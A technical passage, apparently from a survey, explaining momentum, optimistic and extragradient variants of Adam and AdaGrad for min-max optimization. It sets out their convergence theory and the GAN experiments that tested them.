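Convergence over a wider range of step sizes doesn't guarantee fast convergence. Zhang and Wang (2020), in *On the Suboptimality of Negative Momentum for Minimax Optimization*, studied plain gradient steps on problems that are strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y. Near the solution, GDA needs on the order of κ² steps, where κ is the condition number. Simultaneous updates with the best negative momentum need on the order of κ^1.5, while extragradient and optimistic methods need only on the order of κ, the best possible for methods that use only gradients. For κ = 100, that is 10,000, 1,000 and 100 steps, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor that depends on the target accuracy.

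Their analysis also shows that when the eigenvalues fill an ellipse centred on the real axis of the complex plane, the best momentum depends on the ellipse's shape. It is negative if the ellipse is taller than it is wide, so that rotation varies more than curvature, positive if the ellipse is wider than it is tall, and zero if it is a circle. With these values, momentum is as fast as any gradient method on an ellipse. But the eigenvalues that strong convexity and smoothness allow fill a disc with one side cut off, and on that shape negative momentum is slower than the fastest gradient methods.

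For several years these results made negative momentum look like a partial remedy. *Negative Momentum for Convex-Concave Optimization* (Shugart, Wang and Altschuler, 2026) showed that the slower rate comes from simultaneous updates. Its method updates the players in turn, with β = −1/2 for both and a step size of 1/(5L), where L is the smoothness constant. On strongly convex-strongly concave problems it needs order κ steps, like extragradient. It also converges from any starting point on every smooth convex-concave problem that has a saddle point, which nobody had proved for negative momentum. After T steps, the average squared gradient length is at most 300L²/T times the squared starting distance.

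This guarantee uses an average of the gradients, not the iterates. That suits networks, because users rarely average the weights over a whole run. The proof is difficult because the distance to the solution may not fall at every step. Shugart and colleagues used numerical optimization to search for a different quantity that does, built from the players' positions, gradients and last moves, and then verified it symbolically. Their method takes plain gradient steps, so the proof doesn't cover Adam's changing denominators.

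In *Continuous-Time Analysis of Heavy Ball Momentum in Min-Max Games*, Feng, Fujii and colleagues (2025) found that positive momentum converges fastest when the step size is small. They studied heavy-ball momentum, in which each player takes a plain gradient step and adds β times its previous move. In their approximation, the best β for the example game at h = 0.1 is about 0.3. As with Adam-DA, a lower β still allows convergence at larger step sizes when interaction dominates.

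Most of this advantage should disappear in Adam. Heavy-ball momentum adds up past gradients, so β = 0.3 lengthens a run of similar steps by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.4, and a small step size leaves room for these longer steps. Adam's first moment is an average, so raising β doesn't lengthen its steps in this way. In Feng and colleagues' differential equation for Adam-DA, a lower β speeds up local convergence at every step size when rotation dominates, although the approximation breaks down as β approaches −1.

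### How β and ρ steer the gradients

The results so far describe Adam-DA close to an equilibrium, which a GAN may never reach. To understand training farther away, Feng and colleagues study implicit gradient regularization, a tendency of finite steps to favour regions with small or large gradients even though no term in the loss rewards this. In the simplest case, gradient descent on a function f with step size h closely follows the smooth downhill path of f + (h/4)‖∇f‖². The extra term moves the path toward smaller gradients, and its effect grows with h.

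For Adam-DA the corresponding term uses the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, written ‖·‖₁. When ε is negligible, the players behave as though they were following these directions, with each entry divided by the size of its own gradient:

for x: −∇ₓf − (h/2) K ∇ₓ(‖∇ₓf‖₁ − ‖∇ᵧf‖₁)

for y: ∇ᵧf + (h/2) K ∇ᵧ(‖∇ₓf‖₁ − ‖∇ᵧf‖₁)

Here K = (1 + β)/(1 − β) − (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), as in the game xy. When K is positive, each player moves to shrink its own gradient and enlarge the other player's. Most practical settings make K negative, which reverses both effects.

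Which effect is larger depends on the second derivatives. A player's own curvature determines how much it changes its own gradient, and the interaction determines how much it changes the other player's gradient. When the interaction is much stronger than the curvature, the effect on the other player is larger, so a lower K leads to smaller gradients. Both a smaller β and a larger ρ lower K. In minimization there is no other player, so a larger β and a smaller ρ lead to smaller gradients instead.

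When f = xy, the sum ‖∇ₓf‖₁ + ‖∇ᵧf‖₁ is |x| + |y|. The inward bend of Adam's path when ρ is larger than β is therefore an example of this effect, with no curvature to counteract it.

Feng, Fujii and colleagues found a similar effect of β for heavy-ball momentum, and found that it also depends on the order of updates. With simultaneous updates, the max player's correction always enlarges the min player's gradient. With alternating updates, the correction changes sign when β is below 1/3 and shrinks that gradient. They trained GANs on CIFAR-10 with Adam in both orders, and the alternating run had both smaller gradients and a lower (better) FID.

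### Tests on GANs

Gidel and colleagues tested negative momentum on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, using residual networks, alternating updates and the original GAN loss, which is zero-sum but known to be hard to train with. They varied the discriminator's momentum and kept the generator's at 0.5. Negative values generally gave better images. Their explanation is that negative momentum slows the discriminator's learning, which gives the generator more useful gradients. This is different from damping a rotation, but changing only one player's momentum can't separate the two effects.

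Feng and colleagues varied β for both players in their Wasserstein GANs, which used residual or plain convolutional networks and a batch size of 64. At ρ = 0.9, smaller values of β gave smaller average gradients in all four combinations of network and dataset. The table shows the final Inception Scores, which are high when a pretrained classifier confidently classifies each generated image and the images cover many classes.

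| Network and dataset | β = 0.5 | β = 0 | β = −0.2 | β = −0.3 | β = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual, CIFAR-10 | 4.16 | 7.02 | 7.02 | 7.09 | 7.00 |
| Residual, STL-10 | 4.45 | 6.45 | 6.97 | 7.18 | 6.88 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 4.94 | 6.80 | 7.06 | 7.01 | 6.76 |
| Convolutional, STL-10 | 6.78 | 7.59 | 7.38 | 7.79 | 7.52 |

Most of the improvement comes from lowering β to zero. The further gain at −0.3 is clear only for the residual network on STL-10. In the other three cases, it is about the size of the reported spread between runs, or smaller. Lowering β again, to −0.5, reduced the score in all four cases. The evidence for avoiding β = 0.5 in these networks is therefore much stronger than the evidence for using a negative β.

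Raising ρ from 0.3 to 0.9 also shrank the gradients and improved the scores, for example from 6.27 to 7.09 for the residual network on CIFAR-10. The paper gives β = 0 for these runs, but the scores at ρ = 0.9 match the β = −0.3 column almost exactly, so the runs probably used β = −0.3.

Both parameters changed the scores in the predicted direction, but K doesn't explain the size of the changes. For the residual network on CIFAR-10, β = 0.5 with ρ = 0.9 gives K = −16 and a score of 4.16. The run with ρ = 0.3 has K ≈ −1 and should have scored much worse, but it scored 6.27. Something other than K must be lowering the scores of the runs with β = 0.5. Instability is a plausible cause, since the local step-size limit depends strongly on β and not at all on ρ. Changing β or ρ affects both gradient size and image quality, so it is unclear whether small gradients cause better images or only accompany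 them.

Feng and colleagues also tested a self-attention GAN, whose layers can relate distant parts of an image, on the CelebA dataset of celebrity faces. Lower β again gave smaller gradients and better FID. They also ran optimistic Adam, which uses the previous gradient to predict the next one. It beat ordinary Adam with β at zero or above, but not Adam with negative β. Repeating this with convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 gave the same result. If this holds more widely, users could get much of the benefit of a specialized min-max method by changing one setting.

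The CelebA images came from runs of only 10,000 steps, which Feng and colleagues note is fewer than the best GANs usually need. The setting that does best at that point may not do best after longer training. Their theory also assumes exact gradients, although the experiments used minibatches, so the step-size limit and K don't account for the noise that a positive β filters out.

Both predictions about β also hold only when the interaction between the players is stronger than each player's own curvature. Where a network's own curvature is strong, some eigenvalues are nearly real, and positive momentum works better in those directions according to the step-size formula, but the same β applies to every direction. This could be one reason why McWilliams and Gemp's DCGAN did poorly at β = 0.1 and best at moderate values, though they didn't measure the eigenvalues needed to check.

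## Optimistic Adam and ExtraAdam: using a predicted gradient

On the game xy, a gradient from further along the players' path would move them toward the solution. Negative momentum achieves some of this effect by extrapolating from the past. Two older approaches estimate the future gradient more directly. Extragradient takes a trial step and computes the gradient there, while optimistic methods predict it from the last two gradients. Their Adam versions, ExtraAdam and Optimistic Adam, performed well on small GANs but were introduced without convergence proofs.

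### The two updates on xy

Korpelevich published the extragradient method in 1976. With z for both players' variables and F(z) for their stacked gradients, as before, each step has two halves:

trial step: z′ = zₜ₋₁ − h F(zₜ₋₁)

real step: zₜ = zₜ₋₁ − h F(z′)

The real step starts from the original point. The players discard the trial point and keep only its gradient.

On xy with h = 0.1, GDA moves from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1), which is 1.005 from the solution. Extragradient uses (1, 0.1) only as a trial point, where the x-gradient is 0.1 and the y-gradient is 1. It applies these gradients from (1, 0) and lands on (0.99, 0.1), which is 0.995 from the solution. Gidel and colleagues prove that every extragradient step on xy multiplies the squared distance by 1 − h² + h⁴, which is below 1 whenever h is below 1. A GDA step multiplies it by 1 + h².

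Comparing extragradient with an implicit step helps explain the improvement. An implicit step uses the gradient at the point where it ends: zₜ = zₜ₋₁ − hF(zₜ). On xy, it divides the squared distance to the solution by 1 + h², so it converges for any step size h. But because zₜ appears on both sides, each step requires solving an equation, which is impractical for a network. Extragradient instead uses the gradient at the point a GDA step would reach.

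The drawback is a second gradient evaluation at every step. The optimistic update needs only one:

zₜ = zₜ₋₁ − 2h F(zₜ₋₁) + h F(zₜ₋₂)

The update uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one. This equals the current gradient plus its latest change, so the update assumes that the gradient will change by the same amount again. Suppose the first step is plain GDA, from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1). The x-gradient has risen from 0 to 0.1, so its predicted value is 0.2. The y-gradient has stayed at 1, so its predicted value is 1. The next point is therefore (0.98, 0.2), and the distance to the origin falls from 1.005 to 1.0002. A second GDA step would have raised it to 1.010.

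After the first few steps, the optimistic update multiplies the squared distance by (1 + √(1 − 4h²))/2 at each step, for h up to 1/2. The table compares the three methods for h = 0.1 and a starting distance of 1. One gradient evaluation means computing both players' gradients at one point.

| Method | Gradient evaluations per step | Distance after 1,000 steps | Distance after 1,000 evaluations | Converges for h below |
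|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDA | 1 | 145 | 145 | never |
| Extragradient | 2 | 0.007 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Optimistic | 1 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.58 |

Per step, the two corrected methods shrink the distance to the solution about as fast as GDA enlarges it. The optimistic update needs half as many gradient evaluations as extragradient, but it converges for a smaller range of step sizes.

Gidel and colleagues reached the optimistic update by starting from the extragradient method and looking for a way to avoid its extra gradient computation. Their "extrapolation from the past" saves the gradient from the last trial point and uses it to make the next trial step. When the variables are unconstrained, the trial points follow exactly the optimistic update.

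### Putting the correction into Adam

Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *Training GANs with Optimism*, proposed Optimistic Adam. At each step, the min player does the following:

1. Compute the gradient gₜ at the current weights.
2. Update the first moment mₜ and the second moment vₜ once each, as in ordinary Adam.
3. Correct both for bias and form the normalized direction aₜ = m̂ₜ/√(v̂ₜ + ε).
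4. Move to xₜ = xₜ₋₁ − 2h aₜ + h aₜ₋₁.

The max player does the same with the signs in the last line reversed. The correction comes after the division, so the update takes back the previous normalized direction, which was computed with the previous denominator. The only extra resource the method needs compared with Adam is memory for aₜ₋₁.

Gidel and colleagues' ExtraAdam runs Adam in both halves of an extragradient step:

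1. Draw a minibatch and compute the gradient at the current weights.
2. Update both moments with this gradient and correct them for bias.
3. Take an Adam step to a trial point.
4. Draw a new minibatch and compute the gradient at the trial point.
5. Update both moments again, starting from their values in line 2, and correct them for bias.
6. Go back to the original weights and take an Adam step from there.

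The moments therefore take in two gradients per step. With ρ = 0.9, a memory of about ten gradients covers only five steps.

A variant called PastExtraAdam saves a gradient computation by replacing the gradient in line 1 with the one saved from the last trial point. That gradient then enters the averages twice, first when it is new and again when it is reused. PastExtraAdam and Optimistic Adam are therefore different algorithms, even though the methods they are based on are the same without Adam.

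### The original GAN experiments

Daskalakis and colleagues began with a simple GAN whose objective reduces to a shifted version of xy. The data come from a normal distribution with mean (3, 4), the generator only has to learn that mean, and the discriminator is linear. Gradient descent ascent cycled around the correct mean. Momentum, a gradient penalty and extra discriminator steps narrowed the cycle without removing it, whereas the optimistic update converged to the mean. It remained stable with minibatch gradients as long as the batches were reasonably large.

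They then trained Wasserstein GANs on DNA sequences whose true distribution they knew. They generated 40,000 sequences of six nucleotides from a table giving the probability of each nucleotide at each position, and held out 10% of them. Both networks were small and convolutional. They trained 50 models for each combination of optimizer and learning rate and scored each model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the generated and true distributions, which is zero when they match.

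The baselines were gradient descent on its own, with two kinds of momentum, and with AdaGrad. The optimistic methods predicted the next gradient from the last one, a running average, or a discounted average. Optimistic gradient descent had the lowest median divergence when Daskalakis and colleagues picked the model with the lowest discriminator loss on held-out data, and Optimistic Adam had the lowest when they used the model from the last epoch.

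At the time, researchers usually trained the discriminator five times for each generator update, but optimistic descent worked better with a ratio of one to one. Daskalakis and colleagues had expected this, because the prediction relies on the other player changing little between two gradients, and five updates in between make the old gradient a worse predictor.

An experiment on CIFAR-10 compared Adam and Optimistic Adam with one and with five discriminator updates per generator update. It used a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty, which discourages the discriminator from changing too steeply. All runs used a learning rate of h = 10⁻⁴ and decay rates of β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9, taken from earlier work with Adam. Optimistic Adam at one to one had the highest Inception Scores. Adam did poorly at one to one and was still behind at five to one. A follow-up compared the best version of each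 method over 35 runs of 30 epochs. Since the learning rate wasn't tuned separately for each method, the comparison can't show how Adam would do at its best.

Gidel and colleagues searched over learning rates for each method, with separate values for the generator and the discriminator, and kept β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9. Each result is an average over five runs of 500,000 generator updates on CIFAR-10. They used a DCGAN that keeps the discriminator's weights within fixed limits and a larger residual network with a gradient penalty. The penalty appears only in the discriminator's loss, so the residual network's game is not zero-sum, and only the DCGAN experiment is strictly a min-max problem.

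They also tested averaging the weights over training. A uniform average counts every step equally. An exponential moving average (EMA) favours recent steps, and the one for the residual network had a memory of about 10,000 updates. In the table, "simultaneous Adam" is Adam-DA, and "Adam, 5:1" alternates five discriminator updates with one generator update. IS is the best Inception Score of a run (higher is better) and FID is the best Fréchet inception distance (lower is better).

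| Method | DCGAN IS, no average | Residual IS, no average | Residual IS, uniform | Residual FID, no average | Residual FID, uniform | Residual FID, EMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous Adam | 6.05 | 7.51 | 7.68 | 23.7 | 26.3 | 21.9 |
| Adam, 5:1 | 5.45 | 7.57 | 8.01 | 21.7 | 19.9 | 20.7 |
| ExtraAdam | 6.38 | 7.90 | 8.47 | 19.4 | 18.1 | 16.8 |
| PastExtraAdam | 5.98 | 7.84 | 8.01 | 20.0 | 22.5 | 17.9 |
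| Optimistic Adam | 5.74 | 7.98 | 8.18 | 18.9 | 21.2 | 16.9 |

On the residual network, all three corrected methods beat both versions of Adam without weight averaging. Optimistic Adam did slightly better than ExtraAdam while computing half as many gradients per step. On the DCGAN, only ExtraAdam improved on simultaneous Adam, and the two methods that reuse an old gradient did worse. ExtraAdam's best learning rates in that experiment were 2.5 times those of the other methods, which fits Gidel and colleagues' observation that extrapolation allows larger steps.

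A third experiment, with a DCGAN and a gradient penalty, produced similar scores. Without averaging, Adam at 5:1 scored 6.25, ExtraAdam 6.22 and PastExtraAdam 6.27. With uniform averaging, Adam at 5:1 scored highest, with 6.51 to ExtraAdam's 6.35, though ExtraAdam trained considerably faster.

On the residual network, uniform averaging raised the Inception Score of every method but made FID worse for three of the five. Gidel and colleagues noticed that averaged generators produced slightly blurrier images and suggested that FID is more sensitive to blur. EMA improved both scores for every method on this network, including ordinary Adam. It lowered ExtraAdam's FID by 2.6 points, while switching from Adam at 5:1 to ExtraAdam had lowered FID by 2.2. Much of the improvement behind the best result, an FID of 16.8 against a previous record of 21.7, therefore came from EMA, which can be used with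 any optimizer.

*Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) describes similar tests of Adam with an extra-gradient step on CelebA and CIFAR-10. The extra step improved the scores and stabilized training, whereas plain Adam's scores tended to drop noticeably after a while.

All of these GANs are small by current standards, and CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels. In 2025, researchers tried optimism on a much larger generator and saw no benefit.

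### What was proved for plain gradient steps

The proofs cover the updates without Adam. The easiest case is a general bilinear game, f = x times A times y, where A is a matrix. Gidel and colleagues show that such a game splits into independent copies of xy, one for each singular value of A, which measures how strongly the players interact in one direction. The step size in each copy is h times its singular value, so the results for xy apply to each copy. The optimistic update converges if h times the largest singular value is below 0.58, and extragradient converges if it is below 1. The smallest singular value determines the speed of convergence.

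Daskalakis and colleagues' theorem for bilinear games is weaker, guaranteeing only that the last iterate gets within a distance of order √h of the solutions. The remaining distance comes from the method of proof, since the exact calculation shows that the optimistic update converges to a solution. The theorem is still useful because it covers the last iterate, whereas the guarantees for GDA on convex-concave games cover only the average of the iterates. Extragradient already had a last-iterate guarantee on bilinear games, which Tseng proved in 1995.

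Outside bilinear games, Gidel and colleagues assume that F is monotone: the inner product of F(z) − F(w) with z − w is never negative. In min-max problems, this is the convex-concave case. If f has smoothness constant L and is μ-strongly convex in x and μ-strongly concave in y, then extrapolation from the past with h = 1/(4L) multiplies the squared distance to the solution by at most 1 − μ/(4L) per step. For noisy gradients and a bounded domain, they bound the duality gap of the averaged trial points. With a fixed h, the bound levels off at 3.5hσ² for extragradient and 6.5hσ² for extrapolation from the past, where σ² is the variance of the noise. These terms go to zero if h is made smaller for longer runs.

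GANs with neural networks on both sides are not monotone, which raises the more basic question of which points the methods can converge to. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) answer it for small step sizes in *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization*. They call a stationary point stable for a method if a linear approximation of the method around that point doesn't drift away from it. Under mild conditions, every local Nash equilibrium is stable for GDA, and every point that is stable for GDA is stable for the optimistic update. Neither converse holds. From almost every starting point, neither method converges to a point that is unstable for it.

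The optimistic update can therefore converge to more points than GDA, and the additional points aren't local equilibria. One of their examples is f = ½x² + ½y² + 4xy. At the origin, f is at a minimum in the max player's variable, so that player could increase f by moving in either direction. But the two players' curvatures cancel, so the linear dynamics are pure rotation, as on xy. GDA spirals away from the origin, while the optimistic update spirals in because it damps rotation, which is also why it solves xy.

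To see how often this matters, Daskalakis and Panageas built a polynomial in two variables with five stationary points and ran both methods from 10,000 random starting points.

| Where the run ended | GDA | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| The local equilibrium | 78% | 35.4% |
| A non-equilibrium point stable for both methods | 19% | 29% |
| A non-equilibrium point stable only for the optimistic update | 0% | 25.8% |
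| No convergence | 3% | 9.8% |

The polynomial was designed to contain all these types of point, so the percentages don't predict what happens in other problems. In a second test, with ten variables and a local equilibrium placed at the origin, the optimistic update reached the equilibrium from 87% of starting points and GDA from 79.3%.

### Why the proofs don't carry over to the Adam versions

Gidel and colleagues say their interest in ExtraAdam is practical, and they give no convergence proof. Daskalakis and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover Optimistic Adam either. One obstacle to a proof is that plain gradient steps shrink automatically as the players approach the solution, but Adam's division removes this effect.

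The effect is easiest to see with β = ρ = 0 and a negligible ε, where aₜ is the sign of the gradient. Each player in Optimistic Adam then moves by h at every step, or by 3h just after the other player's variable has changed sign. In the earlier example, which used xy with h = 0.1 and started at (0.95, 0.05), the sum |x| + |y| grew from 1 to 1.4 in one revolution. With the optimistic correction, the sum falls from 1 to 0.6 in the first 35 steps. But from step 54 onward, the players cycle through the same four points, at distances between 0.16 and 0.29 from the solution. They can't get closer because no step is shorter than 0.1. The distance scales with h, as it does in Adam's limit cycle.

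A long second-moment memory doesn't remove the problem. Once the second moments settle at a radius R, the effective step size is about √2h/R, which reaches the optimistic method's limit of 0.58 when R is about 2.4h. Below that radius, the steps are too long for the correction to work.

This stall at a distance of order h ends only if ε is large enough to affect the update. When the gradients are much smaller than √ε, Optimistic Adam divides by a constant and becomes the plain optimistic update with a step size of h/√ε. With β = 0, it then converges on xy if h is below 0.58√ε. For ε = 10⁻⁸, this limit is about 6 × 10⁻⁵, which is less than the 10⁻⁴ that Daskalakis and colleagues used on CIFAR-10.

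Momentum is a second obstacle. The optimistic correction puts the update about one step ahead, but a first moment with β = 0.5 lags one step behind, so the two cancel. The table shows the growth rate of the squared distance from the equilibrium on xy, as a multiple of GDA's, for small steps and settled second moments. A negative number means the players move toward the equilibrium.

| β | Adam-DA | Optimistic Adam | ExtraAdam |
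|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 17 | 8.5 |

Optimistic Adam drifts inward only when β is below 1/3, and ExtraAdam only when β is below about 0.41. Daskalakis et al. and Gidel et al. both used β = 0.5 on CIFAR-10. At that value, both methods still drift outward on a game like xy, though more slowly than Adam. Ordinary Adam with β = −0.5 has the same drift as ExtraAdam with β = 0.5 and needs half as many gradients. This may partly explain why Optimistic Adam didn't beat Adam with negative β in Feng et al.'s GANs.

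The natural remedy for the stall is to let h decay. Theory for ordinary minimization supports this in a simpler case, normalized gradient descent, which divides the whole gradient by its length. *Last-Iterate Convergence Rate of Normalized Gradient Descent under Hölder Smoothness* (2026) shows that, for smooth and non-smooth convex functions, a linearly decreasing step size gives the last iterate as good a convergence rate as the best iterate of the run.

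But a decaying h doesn't by itself make Adam converge. In the minimization example where Adam drifts to the worst point, the drift per cycle is proportional to h, so a smaller h slows the drift but doesn't reverse it. Heilman and Mohanty apply a similar argument to Adan and AdaMax, two relatives of Adam. AdaGrad avoids this problem because its growing denominator makes the steps decay without a schedule. Most adaptive extragradient methods with convergence proofs are therefore based on AdaGrad, including several that *Universal Extra-Gradient Method for Stochastic Variational Inequalities* (2026) reviews.

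## Adaptive extragradient methods that provably converge

Convergence proofs for extragradient usually show that every step reduces the squared distance to a solution. Dividing each coordinate by its own denominator can break this argument, even on the game xy. Suppose the denominator is 1 for x and 2 for y. Infinitely small steps then move the players in the direction (−y, x/2), and their squared distance from the origin changes at a rate of −xy. The distance therefore grows whenever x and y have opposite signs, whereas it would stay constant without the denominators.

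### How the denominators change the distance

The remedy is to weight the squared distance by the denominators. In the example, x² + 2y² stays exactly constant. More generally, let H hold one denominator per coordinate, and define the weighted squared distance to a solution z⋆ as

W(z, H) = Σᵢ Hᵢ (zᵢ − z⋆ᵢ)²

A gradient step of size h, with each entry of F(z) divided by its denominator, changes this distance to

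W(z, H) − 2h⟨F(z), z − z⋆⟩ + h² Σᵢ Fᵢ(z)²/Hᵢ

The denominators cancel in the middle term, so convex-concavity or the Minty condition still determines its sign. With fixed denominators, scaled extragradient is extragradient in rescaled coordinates, so the proof for unscaled extragradient still works.

An adaptive method changes the denominators at every step. If step t uses Hₜ₋₁, the extragradient proof shows that, without noise,

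W(zₜ, Hₜ₋₁) ≤ W(zₜ₋₁, Hₜ₋₁) − pₜ

where the progress pₜ is larger when the gradient is larger. Adding up T steps, and leaving out a final term that only helps, gives

p₁ + … + p_T ≤ W(z₀, H₀) + Σₜ [W(zₜ, Hₜ) − W(zₜ, Hₜ₋₁)]

with t running from 1 to T − 1. If the denominators are fixed, every bracket is zero. The total progress then can't exceed the starting distance, so the average squared gradient must fall like 1/T. If the denominators change, the same point zₜ appears with two different weights, and each bracket equals

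Σᵢ (Hₜ,ᵢ − Hₜ₋₁,ᵢ)(zₜ,ᵢ − z⋆ᵢ)²

If the denominators never decrease and every coordinate stays within D of its solution value, the brackets add up to at most D² times the total increase in the denominators, which depends only on their first and last values. Liu and colleagues use this argument for AdaGrad. If the gradients are bounded, AdaGrad's denominators grow at most in proportion to √T, so dividing the sum by T gives a bound of order 1/√T.

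Adam's denominators can fall as well as rise, so the same increase can enter the sum many times. Suppose one denominator alternates between 1 and 2, and its coordinate is at distance 1 from the solution at every rise and at distance 0 at every fall. Each cycle then adds 1 to the sum and subtracts nothing, so after T steps the sum is about T/2 and the bound does not guarantee convergence.

The brackets aren't always harmful. On the game xy, Adam's second moments lag behind the players in a way that makes the brackets sum to a negative number over each revolution. This negative sum is the inward pull that keeps Adam on its limit cycle. A general proof still has to allow for the worst case.

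### One step size for all coordinates

Bach and Levy (2019), in *A Universal Algorithm for Variational Inequalities Adaptive to Smoothness and Noise*, keep the relative weights of the coordinates fixed by using a single adaptive step size. They start from mirror-prox, a version of extragradient that Nemirovski published in 2004 and that also works with other notions of distance. With ordinary distance, universal mirror-prox takes an extragradient step from zₜ₋₁, through the trial point z′ₜ, to zₜ, and projects back onto the domain where necessary. The step size is

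hₜ = D / √(G₀² + Z₁² + … + Zₜ₋₁²)

Zₜ² = (‖z′ₜ − zₜ₋₁‖² + ‖z′ₜ − zₜ‖²) / (5hₜ²)

D measures the size of the domain, and G₀ is the user's guess at G, the largest possible gradient length. The trial point is at most hₜG from the old point and at most 2hₜG from the new one, so the factor of 5 ensures that Zₜ never exceeds G. The step size can only fall, so 1/hₜ acts like a denominator that only grows.

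On an unbounded domain the two moves are proportional to gradients, so the formula is close to AdaGrad's. The difference matters when the solution lies on the boundary, where the gradient needn't be zero. Even after the players had stopped moving, AdaGrad would keep adding to its sum and shrinking its step size, whereas Bach and Levy's sum would stop growing.

On the game xy, with D = 1, G₀ = 5 and a starting point at distance 1 from the solution, h starts at 0.2. Each step brings the players closer to the solution, which makes the next Zₜ smaller, so the sum converges and h levels off at about 0.18. With noisy gradients, each step would add a roughly constant amount to the sum, and h would fall like 1/√t, as a step size should under noise. The same formula handles both cases, so the user doesn't have to specify whether the gradients are noisy.

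With the right constants, ordinary mirror-prox reduces the duality gap to order LD²/T + σD/√T when the gradient changes at a rate of at most L and has noise of variance σ². When the gradient can jump, the gap is of order GD/√T. No method that uses only gradients can improve on these rates in general. Universal mirror-prox matches them up to logarithmic factors without knowing L or σ. With exact gradients, its gap is of order 1/T on smooth problems and √(log T/T) on non-smooth ones. A poor guess at G only makes the constants worse. Earlier methods could adapt to smoothness by line search, but Bach and Levy note that line search is unsuitable for noisy gradients and that those methods need a target accuracy in advance.

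These guarantees apply to the average of the iterates in convex-concave problems on a bounded domain. *Adaptive Extra-Gradient Methods for Min-Max Optimization and Games* (Antonakopoulos, Belmega and Mertikopoulos, 2021) removed the need for bounded gradients, so its method also covers problems whose gradients grow without bound near the edge of the domain.

*Adaptive Gradient Methods for Constrained Convex Optimization and Variational Inequalities* (Ene, Nguyễn and Vladu, 2020) gives every coordinate its own step size, which answers a question that Bach and Levy had left open. The denominator of each step size grows as its coordinate moves. In the version for minimization, a move of a tenth of the domain's width raises the coordinate's denominator by 0.5%. The denominators start at 1, so the user needs to know the width of the domain but doesn't have to estimate the size of the gradients.

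The benefit appears when coordinates differ in smoothness. Suppose the domain is a box with 100 coordinates, where one has a smoothness constant of 100 and the others have constants of 1. The bound for a single step size is proportional to the number of coordinates times the largest constant, which is 10,000. Up to logarithmic factors, Ene and colleagues' bound is proportional to the sum of the constants, which is 199.

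### Optimistic AdaGrad and its AMSGrad counterpart

Liu and colleagues went beyond convex-concave problems, to those that meet the Minty condition. Their Optimistic AdaGrad adds AdaGrad's denominators to extrapolation from the past:

trial step: z′ₜ = zₜ₋₁ − h gₜ₋₁/Hₜ₋₁

real step: zₜ = zₜ₋₁ − h gₜ/Hₜ₋₁

Here gₜ is the minibatch gradient at z′ₜ, and each coordinate is divided separately. A coordinate's denominator is M plus the square root of the sum of its squared gradients so far, where M is an upper bound on the size of any gradient entry. Both halves of a step use the same denominators, whereas ExtraAdam updates its moments between the halves. Liu and colleagues point out that the method is a special case of Optimistic Adam, with β = 0, ρ approaching 1 and a decaying step size.

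The theorem assumes bounded gradients and iterates, and it requires h to be at most M/(9L). The effective step size therefore starts no higher than 1/(9L), the same limit as for the version without scaling, and only falls from there. Because the user has to know L to set h, Optimistic AdaGrad is adaptive but not parameter-agnostic.

The convergence rate depends on a number α that describes how fast the denominators grow. Liu and colleagues assume that in every coordinate, the square root of the sum of squared gradients is at most Mt^α after t steps. If a coordinate's gradients keep the same size, the root grows like √t, so α is 1/2. If the gradients shrink, or are zero most of the time, α can be smaller. The telescoping sum then bounds the average squared gradient over T steps by a term of order T^(α−1), so reaching δ² takes on the order of δ^(−2/(1−α)) steps. The non-adaptive version needs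 on the order of δ⁻⁴ gradient evaluations and minibatches that grow as δ shrinks, while Optimistic AdaGrad can use a fixed minibatch size.

This comparison makes Optimistic AdaGrad look better than it should, because its bound divides each squared gradient entry by the current denominator before averaging. As the denominators grow, a gradient of the same length counts for less. To bound the ordinary gradient length, we have to multiply the bound by the largest denominator, which is of order T^α, and the step count becomes δ^(−2/(1−2α)). The table shows both step counts and their values at δ = 0.01, ignoring constants.

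| α | Weighted gradient | Steps | Ordinary gradient | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | δ^−4 | 100 million | no guarantee | – |
| 0.25 | δ^−2.67 | 220,000 | δ^−4 | 100 million |
| 0.2 | δ^−2.5 | 100,000 | δ^−3.33 | 4.6 million |
| 0.07 | δ^−2.15 | 20,000 | δ^−2.33 | 45,000 |

For the ordinary gradient, then, the method has a better guarantee than δ⁻⁴ only if α is below 1/4.

Liu and colleagues measured α in two GAN runs with a batch size of 64. It was 0.2 for a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a Wasserstein GAN on photographs of bedrooms. Both values are low enough that the adaptive guarantee is better, and Liu and colleagues suggest that this slow growth explains why adaptive methods do well on GANs.

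The measurements are weaker evidence than they look. Minibatch noise adds a roughly constant amount to the sum of squares at every step, so if the noise persists, α must eventually reach 1/2. A finite run can still give a much lower value if the gradients are largest at the start, because the later ones need many steps to add up to a comparable amount. Liu and colleagues also fitted their curves to the total over all coordinates, while the theorem requires the bound to hold for each coordinate. Finally, α depends on the path the algorithm takes, so nobody can know it before the run.

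On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues compared Optimistic AdaGrad with its non-adaptive version and with Adam using five discriminator updates per generator update. They tuned the learning rates at a batch size of 64 and reused them at 128 and 256. Both adaptive methods consistently beat the non-adaptive one. The two performed about equally well at a batch size of 64, but Optimistic AdaGrad converged faster at 128 and 256.

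Liu and colleagues also trained a self-attention GAN on ImageNet with a batch size of 128. Optimistic AdaGrad had a better Inception Score and FID than simultaneous Adam with the same learning rates, 10⁻³ for the generator and 4 × 10⁻⁵ for the discriminator. Alternating Adam collapsed with the learning rates the GAN's designers had chosen for a batch size of 256. Liu and colleagues say that alternating Adam would probably have worked with more tuning.

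Barazandeh, Tarzanagh and Michailidis (2021), in *Solving a Class of Non-Convex Min-Max Games using Adaptive Momentum Methods*, replaced AdaGrad's sum with denominators like AMSGrad's and added a first moment. They call the method ADAM³. Its denominator is the root of aₜ, which follows

aₜ = λaₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ) max(aₜ₋₁, vₜ)

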